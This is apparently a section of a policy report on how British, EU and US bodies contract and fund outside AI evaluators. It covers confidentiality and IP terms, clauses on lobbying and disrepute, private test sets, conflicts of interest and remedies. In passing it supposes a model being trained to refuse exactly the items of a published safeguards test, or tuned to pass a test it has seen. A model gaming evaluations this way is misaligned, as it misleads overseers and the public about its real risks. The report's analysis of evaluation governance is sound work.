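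Copyright protects the wording of a report and not the facts in it, so ownership alone would not stop a supplier from describing its findings. The confidentiality terms are a bigger obstacle. Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* (2020), a version for another purchasing system, allows a supplier to disclose the buyer's confidential information only with written consent or in a few listed cases, such as when a court requires it. The supplier also needs written consent to "publicise the Contracts or any part of them". A supplier that receives a request for information must tell the buyer within 48 hours, and the buyer's decision about what to release "does not need to be reasonable".

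The wording in AISI's contracts may differ slightly, since DSIT has used at least two other versions. It used version 1.0.2 for Faculty's survey of safeguards in October 2024 and version 1.0.1 for its contract with RAND Europe in December 2025.

These terms are for any public body that buys AI services, such as a council that wants a chatbot, and they don't suit research very well. They contain no procedure for submitting a draft paper and no deadline for a reply. If AISI's staff are busy, a supplier could wait months for an answer even though nobody has decided to refuse.

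DSIT and its suppliers can agree exceptions to the standard rules in the order form. For Faculty's survey, DSIT entered "None" under special terms, so the standard rules apply. In another contract with Faculty two months later, DSIT added a term that gives AISI the intellectual property but gives Faculty a permanent licence to reuse it if it tells AISI first. AISI can refuse only with "reasonable justification". Faculty therefore has a good chance of reusing the work, though the term doesn't mention publication and probably doesn't override the confidentiality rules.

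GCA advertises RM6200 as having "bespoke" intellectual property terms for AI. These terms don't seem to be in the main agreement with suppliers, since the only special term in Crown Commercial Service's *DPS Appointment Form* (2022) is about liability. They may be in the optional schedule for IT services, which DSIT included in Faculty's second contract but not its first. The standard version of that schedule normally lets buyers open-source software written for them.

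The government has more flexible templates. GCA's *Call-Off Schedule 1 (Intellectual Property Rights)* lets a buyer choose one of several options for owning and licensing new work. DSIT could have offered such a choice on the supplier list it planned for AISI in 2025.

### The EU's contracts

The European Commission wants new tests that are "private to the Commission". Its standard service contract supports this by giving the EU worldwide ownership of the results a contractor produces for it. Other EU bodies use similar contracts. One from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, has separate articles on confidentiality, ownership of results and conflicts of interest.

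Contractors keep the rights to work they bring to a contract. SecureBio therefore still owns its Virology Capabilities Test, even if the AI Office uses it alongside the new tests. If SecureBio wrote an improved version under the contract, the EU would own the new questions.

When contractors use the results themselves, the standard contract requires them to state that they did the work for the EU and that the opinions are their own. They must also keep secret anything either side has marked confidential in writing.

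Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in doing so. It protects trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, and criminal or administrative proceedings. An outside evaluator that examines a model for the Commission would have to comply even if its contract had no confidentiality clause. The article allows the exceptions in EU trade secrets law, which protect people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

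The privacy rule in the tender applies to "evaluation tools", so it may not cover everything else the contractors produce. The Commission could publish the reference procedure and reporting template without revealing any test questions, which would let developers and other evaluators report their own results in the same way. The risk models and thresholds are more sensitive, since a risk model for a biological attack describes how to carry one out, and a developer that knows the exact threshold may aim to stay just below it.

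### American contracts and CRADAs

US agencies normally choose between two standard clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchases. Under the general data clause, the government gets "unlimited rights" in data that the contractor first produces under the contract, so it can use and publish them for any purpose. The contractor can usually publish them too. The contractor can claim copyright in articles for scientific journals without permission, but needs permission for most other material, including software and test sets. When it claims copyright, it must acknowledge the government's sponsorship and give the contract number.

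The second clause is for "special works". The contractor can't use, release or publish anything it produces under the contract without written permission, and the agency can make the contractor hand over the copyright. Agencies can use this clause for material meant for internal use or for software whose release could harm their mission, and secret test questions would fit either description.

If NIST chooses the general clause, a supplier like SecureBio could write a paper about its biology tests and perhaps sell similar ones elsewhere. Under the special works clause, it would need NIST's permission even to describe them.

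CRADA partners have more protection. Each side normally owns what its own staff invent, and the government gets a licence to use the partner's inventions for its own purposes. NIST can't disclose trade secrets that a partner brings to the project. It can also withhold joint results for up to five years, even from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, if they would have counted as trade secrets had the partner produced them alone. If CAISI and OpenMined developed a method that qualified in June 2026, for instance, NIST could keep it confidential until June 2031.

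This protection helps companies share commercially valuable work, but it can also delay when other evaluators learn of a better method. CAISI and OpenMined plan to use their work in voluntary standards, so they will have to publish at least part of it.

### Lobbying and criticism

British grant recipients can't use their grants for lobbying. DSIT's sample agreement defines this as paying an outside firm or the recipient's own staff to try to influence Parliament, the government, political activity, legislation or regulation. But recipients can use the money to give evidence to parliamentary committees, meet ministers about the grant programme, answer relevant consultations and give independent advice that fits the purpose of the grant.

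In February 2016, the Cabinet Office announced a clause that would have barred recipients from using grants to influence Parliament or the government. Scientists objected that it would stop them from advising ministers. The government paused the clause before it took effect and later replaced it with rules that list what recipients may do.

The line between giving evidence and lobbying is still sometimes unclear. An evaluator could use its grant to tell a committee that models have become better at hacking. It could probably also recommend compulsory testing if asked. But it would have to use other money to pay an employee to persuade MPs to vote for compulsory testing. Evaluators with donors can do this easily, but one funded only by DSIT grants has no other money to use.

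Contracts generally restrict lobbying less than grants do, because a supplier earns its fee and can usually spend the profit as it likes. But American law bars contractors from using federal money to lobby for particular contracts or grants, and American charities must keep lobbying to a small part of their activity, whoever pays them. In the EU, the more likely problem is a conflict of interest, for example if a contractor helps the AI Office set a threshold while advising a developer that has to stay below it.

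Other clauses could discourage evaluators from criticising the institute that pays them. Under the 2021 Core Terms, a buyer can end a contract immediately if the supplier or its affiliates "embarrass" it or "diminish the public trust" in it. The supplier must then pay the buyer's reasonable costs of finding a replacement for the rest of the contract.

DSIT's grant agreement has a similar rule. If a director or employee of the recipient brings DSIT into disrepute during the grant, DSIT can stop paying and demand the whole grant back. The recipient must also report anything that could damage DSIT's reputation or the project's. Suppose a recipient finds that one of AISI's published tests has wrong answers in its marking scheme. The recipient can publish the error, but it might have to warn DSIT first, and it can't be sure how DSIT will react.

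There is no record of DSIT trying to use the clause this way, and it would struggle to defend doing so in public. It has paid SaferAI to find faults in AISI's methods. The clauses may still lead a cautious evaluator to soften a report, especially one that hopes for another contract.

### Why institutes keep tests private

A published test can end up in a model's training data. Suppose a test has 200 questions and a model can answer 60% of them without having seen them before. If 50 of the questions and their answers leak into the next model's training data, that model will get those 50 right and 60% of the other 150, for a total of 140. Its score rises to 70% although it has learned nothing useful. An institute that didn't know about the leak would conclude that the model had become more dangerous. A developer could also make a model look safer than it is by training it to refuse the exact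 requests in a published safeguards test, while similar requests still work.

Running a private test can also leak it through the developer's logs, so AISI and the Commission try to avoid logging. Private tests last longer than public ones but still need replacing.

Some tests are dangerous to publish. Pattern Labs could supply new attacks on leading AI systems under its safeguards contract with DSIT. If it published a working attack before the developer had fixed the weakness, anyone could use that attack. The marking scheme for a biology test can be more dangerous than the questions, because it may reveal which step of a procedure novices usually get wrong and how to correct the mistake.

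Developers also have secrets, and AISI can test unreleased models only because companies let it. A company might refuse access next time if an evaluator revealed a model's abilities, or even its existence, before launch. Evaluators that use AISI's access will normally have to accept the conditions AISI has agreed with the company.

Enforcement creates an additional problem for the AI Office. A developer under investigation could adjust its model to pass a test it had seen. But if the Commission wants to fine the developer based on a private test, EU law gives the developer a right to respond to the evidence. The Commission may then have to show the developer much of the test and buy a new one for the next investigation.

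### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. In 2025, FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge. It estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. Experts had written and reviewed these questions, and FutureHouse could find the errors only because the test was public. If a private test had the same error rate, a perfect model would score about 71%, and the institute might mistake the test's errors for gaps in the model's knowledge.

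AISI and the AI Office can reduce this risk by paying a second supplier to check the answers, if they budget for it. They can also publish the method and scores without the questions. Outsiders could then see, for example, that the model got only one attempt at each task, but they couldn't tell whether the tasks were good.

Evaluators lose a product that they could sell again. Suppose a firm builds a hacking test for the AI Security Institute (AISI) at a cost of £300,000 and charges £330,000. Licensing the test to three AI developers for £60,000 each would earn it another £180,000, six times its original profit, but the standard terms prevent this. The firm could charge AISI more to compensate, but it might then lose the contract to a lower bidder. AISI's offer to license agent scaffolds through its bounty was better in this respect, since a licence usually leaves the owner free to sell to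 others.

The work may also do little for the evaluator's reputation. A young firm that spends nine months on private research has no paper to show donors or future customers. They have to rely on the fact that AISI hired it.

The public can't easily check what the government has bought either. DSIT blacked out the subject, dates and price in a published contract with Trail of Bits. In Faculty's second contract, DSIT withheld the company's registration number as personal data, although the number is public and appears in the first contract. DSIT was more open about its contract with RAND Europe, where the information agreed to be confidential is the technical bid, the cost breakdown and contact details.

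People can request unpublished material under freedom of information laws, but Britain, the United States and the EU all have exemptions that could cover private tests. The British and American laws protect commercial and national security information. The EU can withhold documents to protect commercial interests or investigations, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them.

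### What funded evaluators have published

The clearest example of published work by a paid evaluator is AgentHarm, a set of 110 basic harmful tasks for AI agents from Gray Swan and AISI. The tasks cover crimes such as fraud and harassment, and the researchers held some back to detect leaks. In its contract with Gray Swan, DSIT described the hacking exercises as "non-public" but did not describe the safeguards tests that way, according to *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement*, Stotles' copy of the award notice. If AgentHarm came out of this contract, AISI sensibly kept the hacking exercises private while allowing safeguards tests to be published.

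Holding back part of a test is a useful compromise. If a model scores 80% on the public tasks and 60% on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen the public tasks before. FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, a set of more than 2,400 biology questions, in July 2024 but kept about a fifth of them private. Its contract with AISI had ended three months earlier, and it is not clear whether any of AISI's money went into LAB-Bench.

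AISI publishes a lot of research under its own name, some of which depends on suppliers. In December 2025, the journal *Science* published a study by researchers from AISI and several universities on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. The researchers recruited about 77,000 participants through Prolific. AISI has been more careful with dangerous capabilities. When it published its first test results in May 2024, it identified the five models by colour instead of by name.

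Most of the AISI contracts seem to have led to no published reports, including those with Ginkgo Bioworks, Signature Science, Gryphon Scientific and Deloitte. This doesn't mean that AISI refused permission, since a company like Deloitte earns little from scientific papers and may never have asked.

An evaluator has the best chance of publishing contract work if it writes the paper with AISI staff, as Gray Swan did, because the people who would have to approve the paper then want it to appear. But AISI's researchers also have a say in what the paper contains, and they are less likely to want to co-author one that criticises AISI.

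The newer programmes are too recent to judge. The AI Office's contractors have announced their roles and described their tasks in general terms, but they only started work around the beginning of 2026. The Alignment Project announced its 60 grants in February 2026, and university teams often take a year or more to publish a paper after receiving a grant.

### Reports that governments held back

A government can withhold evaluation results without forbidding anyone to publish, as NIST did with a red-teaming report. In October 2024, NIST and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, held a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia. Participants attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had a report on the exercise ready before the Biden administration left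 office but never released it. People involved told the magazine that NIST held back several AI documents because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

It is unclear whether NIST paid Humane Intelligence, and this exercise was separate from the US AI Safety Institute's tests of unreleased models. But the reason WIRED's sources gave was political and unrelated to dangerous information.

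British research in other fields has had the same problem. In a 2016 report for the charity Sense about Science, Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal court judge, examined delays to government-commissioned research. The report, *Missing Evidence*, found that the government spent about £2.5 billion a year on research for policy. Only four of 24 departments kept a database of the studies they had commissioned, so most couldn't readily say which ones they had published.

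A review of food banks is a typical case of delayed publication. The environment department commissioned it from researchers at the University of Warwick and had it by the summer of 2013. Food banks were a politically awkward subject at the time, and the department did not publish the review until February 2014. Nobody outside government could use it during the months of public argument before then.

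Sedley recommended creating a central register of commissioned research and writing a commitment to prompt publication into research contracts. The government's social researchers already had a rule that departments should publish within 12 weeks of agreeing the final report, though Sedley's evidence suggests that departments did not always follow such rules. The government has since built a public registry of evaluations of its own policies, but this covers only part of what Sedley proposed and does not include tests of AI models.

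Some of AISI's results could help criminals, unlike those of a study of food banks, so its delays are harder for outsiders to judge. If AISI held back a report on hacking for six months, outsiders couldn't tell from the delay alone whether a developer needed time to fix a weakness or the results would embarrass a minister who had just signed a deal with that developer.

University research contracts often handle this with a time limit. The sponsor gets perhaps 30 to 90 days to read a draft and ask for specific secrets to be removed, and then the researchers can publish. AISI could put a similar clause in the special terms of its order forms. AISI could still keep the test questions and any working attacks private, but a supplier would know when it could publish the rest.

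## Does government money make evaluators more independent?

Government money makes an evaluator less dependent on AI developers but more dependent on the government. Its independence also depends on who chooses it, sets the questions and controls publication. The best evidence comes from other fields, especially an experiment with pollution auditors in India and a survey of British academics who did research for the government.

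### The case for public money

An evaluator that sells tests to AI developers has a reason to go easy on them. Suppose one developer's £300,000 contract provides half of an evaluator's income. If the evaluator reports that a new model is too dangerous to release, the developer may hire somebody else next time, and other developers may avoid the evaluator too. The evaluator can prevent this without lying, by stopping its tests a little early or choosing the milder of two reasonable ways to describe a result. If the government pays instead, the developer can't take the contract away.

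Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat faced the same temptation. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half to the new system and left the rest on the old one.

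| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

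Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as meeting the pollution standard. The new system cut false reports by about 80%. Factories under the new system also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using better auditors.

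The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from changing who paid. The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, the source and size of the fee, and the checks at the same time, and say they can't separate the effects. The higher fee alone might have helped, since an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without checks, for example, a factory could still bribe an auditor paid from the central fund.

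Evidence from credit ratings bears more directly on the question of who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business to lose. This fits the idea that evaluators favour whoever pays them, though the study was not an experiment.

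Government contracts for AI testing resemble the Gujarat system only in part. The government pays, and the developer doesn't choose the evaluator. But the government picks the evaluator itself instead of assigning one at random, and a fixed-price contract pays the same for a careless result as for an accurate one, as long as the government accepts the work. AI results are also harder to check, because two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about how much a model would help a terrorist, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers.

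Public money also doesn't give an evaluator access to unreleased models. In Britain and the United States, developers can still refuse access. The LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations have ended up helping AI companies. It names Apollo Research, METR and AISI as the leading examples, even though AISI is part of the government. One commenter rejected criticism of evaluators based on who they associate with, but took more seriously the claim that some fear losing access to models if they speak out. The EU's power to demand access could remove this fear, at least for evaluations that the AI Office orders.

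### When the government is the client

A publicly funded evaluator has a new client to please, and governments have their own interests in AI. A minister who has just announced a large investment by an AI company may not want a report that the company's latest model is dangerous. An institute seeking a bigger budget may prefer alarming results. A government that sees China as a rival may be pleased if Chinese models do badly.

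*Evaluation under contract* (2014), by the LSE GV314 Group, looked for this kind of pressure in British policy research. The group, staff and students at the London School of Economics, emailed 357 academics who had recently worked on research for government departments, and just over 200 replied. Most of their projects evaluated government policies, such as a scheme to provide handymen for elderly and disabled people.

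In the survey, 52% of the academics said that officials had asked for substantial changes to their findings, defined as changes to how the findings should be interpreted or how much weight they should carry. Of the 89 who described their response, 74% reached a compromise, 20% made the changes and 5% refused. One academic complained of "a huge pressure to spin findings to fit their agenda".

Departments' requests for changes did not clearly make the reports more favourable. Of the academics who were asked for no changes, 46% wrote a report that supported the policy, compared with 52% of those who compromised, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 15% of those who made the changes as asked wrote a supportive report, but there were just 13 of them. Several academics said they had accepted changes of wording but refused any that contradicted their data.

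Departments seem to have had more influence at the start. When the researchers set the questions, 23% of reports supported the policy, compared with 50% when the government set them and 57% when the two set them together. One academic said civil servants had replaced the whole sample of case studies, which gave more weight to people who sympathised with the policy. Another said the department had not allowed a comparison with a realistic control group.

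Some of this difference may have an innocent explanation, since departments may write detailed questions for well-established programmes, which may also work best. But the choice of question could still skew results in AI testing. If an institute asks only whether a model's safeguards stop novices, an evaluator could honestly give a reassuring answer about a model that an expert could misuse within minutes, leaving the public with the wrong impression.

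The survey probably understates the pressure. Academics have a reputation to protect, so they may not admit that they gave in. The group found most of them through published reports, which would miss researchers whose only report was never published. The survey also left out commercial researchers, because none replied to the group's early emails. This is a serious gap for AI evaluation, where many suppliers are companies. In the 206 published reports the group read, 58% of those by private consultants were positive, compared with 52% of those by academics and 62% of those by the government's own researchers. These differences were not statistically significant.

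A government can weaken an evaluation through the way it commissions the work, as well as through political pressure. Cox and Barbrook-Johnson (2021), in *How does the commissioning process hinder the uptake of complexity-appropriate evaluation?*, list tight funding, unhelpful deadlines and officials who lack the skills to commission research among the problems. For example, an eight-week contract can lead to a shallow test even if everyone involved wants accurate results.

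AI evaluators have one advantage over the academics in the survey, because they usually test a company's product, and a bad result embarrasses the government less than a finding that its own policy has failed. This advantage disappears if the government has promoted the model or uses it to provide public services.

One academic told the LSE GV314 Group that officials who commission research sometimes see themselves as protecting it from their colleagues in policy teams. AISI has many technical staff who can do this, and its grant managers are researchers. CAISI's staff may find this harder if more of their work moves to the White House.

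### Clauses on disrepute

Under DSIT's sample grant agreement for the Alignment Project, a recipient can lose its grant if its staff bring the department into disrepute, or if another of its funders seems likely to do so. If DSIT demands the money back, the recipient has 30 days to repay it.

If DSIT thinks the recipient can fix the problem, it must explain how and allow a reasonable time before acting. Otherwise, it can act immediately.

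Suppose an evaluator has received £150,000 of a £200,000 grant and then accepts £50,000 from a campaign group. A few weeks later, protesters from the group break into a government building. DSIT might let the evaluator solve the problem by returning the group's £50,000. If not, the evaluator might have to repay the £150,000 within a month, even though it has already spent the money on wages.

The clause on directors and employees, unlike the one on other funders, doesn't expressly require DSIT to act reasonably, though a court might still expect it to. Most disputes under the agreement go first to the grant manager and the recipient's representative, but disputes about DSIT's right to withhold money or end the agreement don't have to. A recipient that disagreed with DSIT on those matters might have little choice but to go to court, which few small evaluators could afford.

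The clause on other funders could in theory make evaluators more independent by discouraging them from taking money from a disreputable AI developer. But DSIT would find it awkward to use the clause against the largest developers, because several of them help pay for the Alignment Project. It could more easily use the clause against a funder that criticises the government.

### Evaluators that work for both sides

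Several of the AI Office's contractors also work with the companies it regulates. METR now advises the Commission on the risk of losing control of AI, and The Irish Times reports that it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. METR reported no income from services in 2024, so it doesn't seem to have charged developers for tests that year. But it needs their cooperation to study unreleased models.

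An evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if no money changes hands. Suppose it advises a developer that an AI agent is safe to release as long as it can't complete tasks that take a person more than eight hours. A year later, the AI Office asks the same evaluator where to set its own threshold. If the evaluator now thinks four hours would be safer, it can't say so without admitting that its earlier advice was wrong and that the developer may have released a dangerous model.

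Developers can also fund an evaluator indirectly. FAR.AI, which leads the EU's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, describes itself as an "independent nonprofit" in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. FAR.AI and its partner SecureBio have both received grants from the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers help to finance. Giving money through a fund makes it harder for a developer to reward a particular result, but an evaluator that wants another grant still has some reason not to upset the fund's donors.

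The European Commission's public notice for the AI safety tender doesn't mention conflicts of interest, but the Commission normally deals with them in the tender specifications and the contract. In another 2025 tender from the same department, the Commission's *Tender Specifications* include a declaration that the bidder has no conflict of interest and no "professional conflicting interest", meaning other work that could stop a contractor from doing the job properly. The Commission's *Service Contract* (2025) for an environmental project has a clause on both.

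Under the Commission's standard wording, a contractor and its subcontractors must prevent such conflicts, and report and correct any that arise. The Commission can demand further action. For example, it could ask METR to keep staff who advise a developer away from work on the EU's thresholds. This would be difficult in a small organisation where only a few people understand the subject.

British recipients have similar duties. DSIT's sample grant agreement requires them to have procedures for managing "any actual or perceived bias or conflicts of interest", but it doesn't ban them from working for developers.

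The EU has stricter rules for independent experts who evaluate a particular model for the European Commission. They must be independent of every AI provider, not just the one whose model they are evaluating. Under the rules that took effect on 10 August 2026, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, as well as any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months.

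For an evaluation that starts on 1 March 2027, the Commission would therefore have to look back at least to 1 March 2026. The rule covers unpaid contracts too, so an agreement that gives an evaluator free access to a model could count. But the Commission only has to take contracts into account, and they don't automatically disqualify anyone. If they did, it might have to reject most of the people who know how to test the latest models.

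The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. The regulation gives no reason for this, but an expert who depends on repeat appointments may be tempted to reach the conclusions the Commission wants. Each expert must declare any interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

Developers can object to the expert the Commission appoints to test their model. To have the expert removed through an objection alone, they must "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the legal requirements. This standard makes it harder for a developer to remove a tough evaluator by complaining about a minor connection to a competitor.

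### Company money in the Alignment Project

AI developers help pay for the Alignment Project. Without OpenAI's £5.6 million, it could have funded about 12 fewer grants of average size.

This arrangement resembles Gujarat's central fund in that OpenAI says it doesn't influence which projects receive money. But it is weaker because developers contribute voluntarily and can stop at any time, so AISI has a reason to keep them happy. The funders can also score applications by their own criteria, which gives them more say than the factories had under Gujarat's new system.

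The risk of bias seems fairly low for most of the 60 projects, because they develop ways to make AI safer rather than judge particular products. A mathematician who works on the theory of incentives has little to gain by favouring OpenAI. The risk would be higher for a project that compared the safety of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, since both companies fund the programme.

Public funders can have ties to developers. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, and Anthropic both support the Alignment Project. In 2026, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as ARIA's chair. The chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what checks the government had made.

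Clifford then resigned as ARIA's chair, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. ARIA is also a customer of Anthropic, and Anthropic said Clifford had played no part in their commercial discussions. There is no sign that his two roles affected any Alignment Project grant.

### Possible remedies

Governments could make evaluators more independent in several ways. Each deals with a different source of pressure, so they would work better together than alone.

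| Remedy | Problem it would reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory levy on developers | Developers withdrawing their money | A new law and disputes over who pays |
| Random assignment | Clients choosing lenient evaluators | Poor matches in specialist fields |
| Repeat tests | Careless or dishonest results | About 20% more to repeat one test in five |
| Accreditation | Unqualified evaluators and close ties to developers | Paperwork, especially for small evaluators |
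| Disclosure of funding | Hidden conflicts of interest | Less privacy for donors and customers |
| Guaranteed right to publish | Governments burying results | Time to review drafts for dangerous information |

A levy would require every large developer to pay into a fund that a public body used to hire evaluators. A developer that disliked a result could not reduce its payment. The government could also find it harder to cut the testing budget if the law reserved the money for testing. But the public body would still choose the evaluators, so they would still want to please the government.

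The Commission already charges very large online platforms a yearly fee for supervising them under the Digital Services Act. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee in court, and in 2025 they won a ruling that the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the method for calculating it. AI developers would probably dispute the details of a levy too.

Random assignment would stop both developers and governments from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. It works best when many evaluators can do the job. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, 34 audit firms were working in the sample, but AISI received only three bids for its £950,000 contract for chemistry and biology tests. If one of three suppliers has a conflict of interest and another lacks the right experience, only one is left and the assignment can't be random.

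Repeat tests are cheaper than they may sound. If a test costs £300,000 and an institute repeats one in five at full price, the repeats add an average of £60,000 per test. Repeating a computer-based test may cost much less, because the questions and software already exist. Uplift studies would cost much more to repeat, because they need new participants. The second evaluator would also need access to the same version of the model, and the developer may have changed the model since the first test.

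The AI Office's planned scoring system for external evaluators resembles accreditation. The European Commission says evaluators should be free from a developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence", and participants in its July 2026 workshop commented on how to score the financial and managerial parts. The Commission's description doesn't mention independence from governments. The Commission told workshop applicants that the workshop would not cover the independent experts the Commission itself appoints.

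Gujarat's experience suggests that accreditation isn't enough. Under the old system, the regulator certified audit teams and rechecked them every two years. Team members needed relevant degrees, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Auditors still produced many false reports, because factories chose and paid them. A scoring system could avoid this problem if it gave low marks for financial dependence and developers had a good reason to choose evaluators with high scores.

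The cheapest remedy would be for evaluators to publish how much they receive from each government and developer, including free computing and access to models. Readers could see, for example, that an evaluator gets 40% of its income from the institute whose methods it is praising. Some evaluators, including METR, don't publish these amounts. DSIT's grant recipients have to tell the department about other money for the same project, but they don't have to tell the public. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, and readers may not know how much to discount a result because of it.

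A guaranteed right to publish, after a fixed period for the institute to review the draft, would protect evaluators from a government that wanted to suppress an embarrassing report. Some evaluators would still hold back for fear of losing the next contract. The right would also have to exclude developers' secrets, or developers might refuse to give evaluators access.

The right to publish would come too late to help with the most important problem in the LSE survey, the government's control over the research questions. An institute could address this by letting the evaluator choose how to spend a fixed part of each contract, say 10%. On a £500,000 contract, the evaluator would have £50,000 to test something the institute had not thought of or had preferred not to ask about. The institute would get slightly less of the work it ordered, and some of the evaluator's ideas would produce nothing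 useful.
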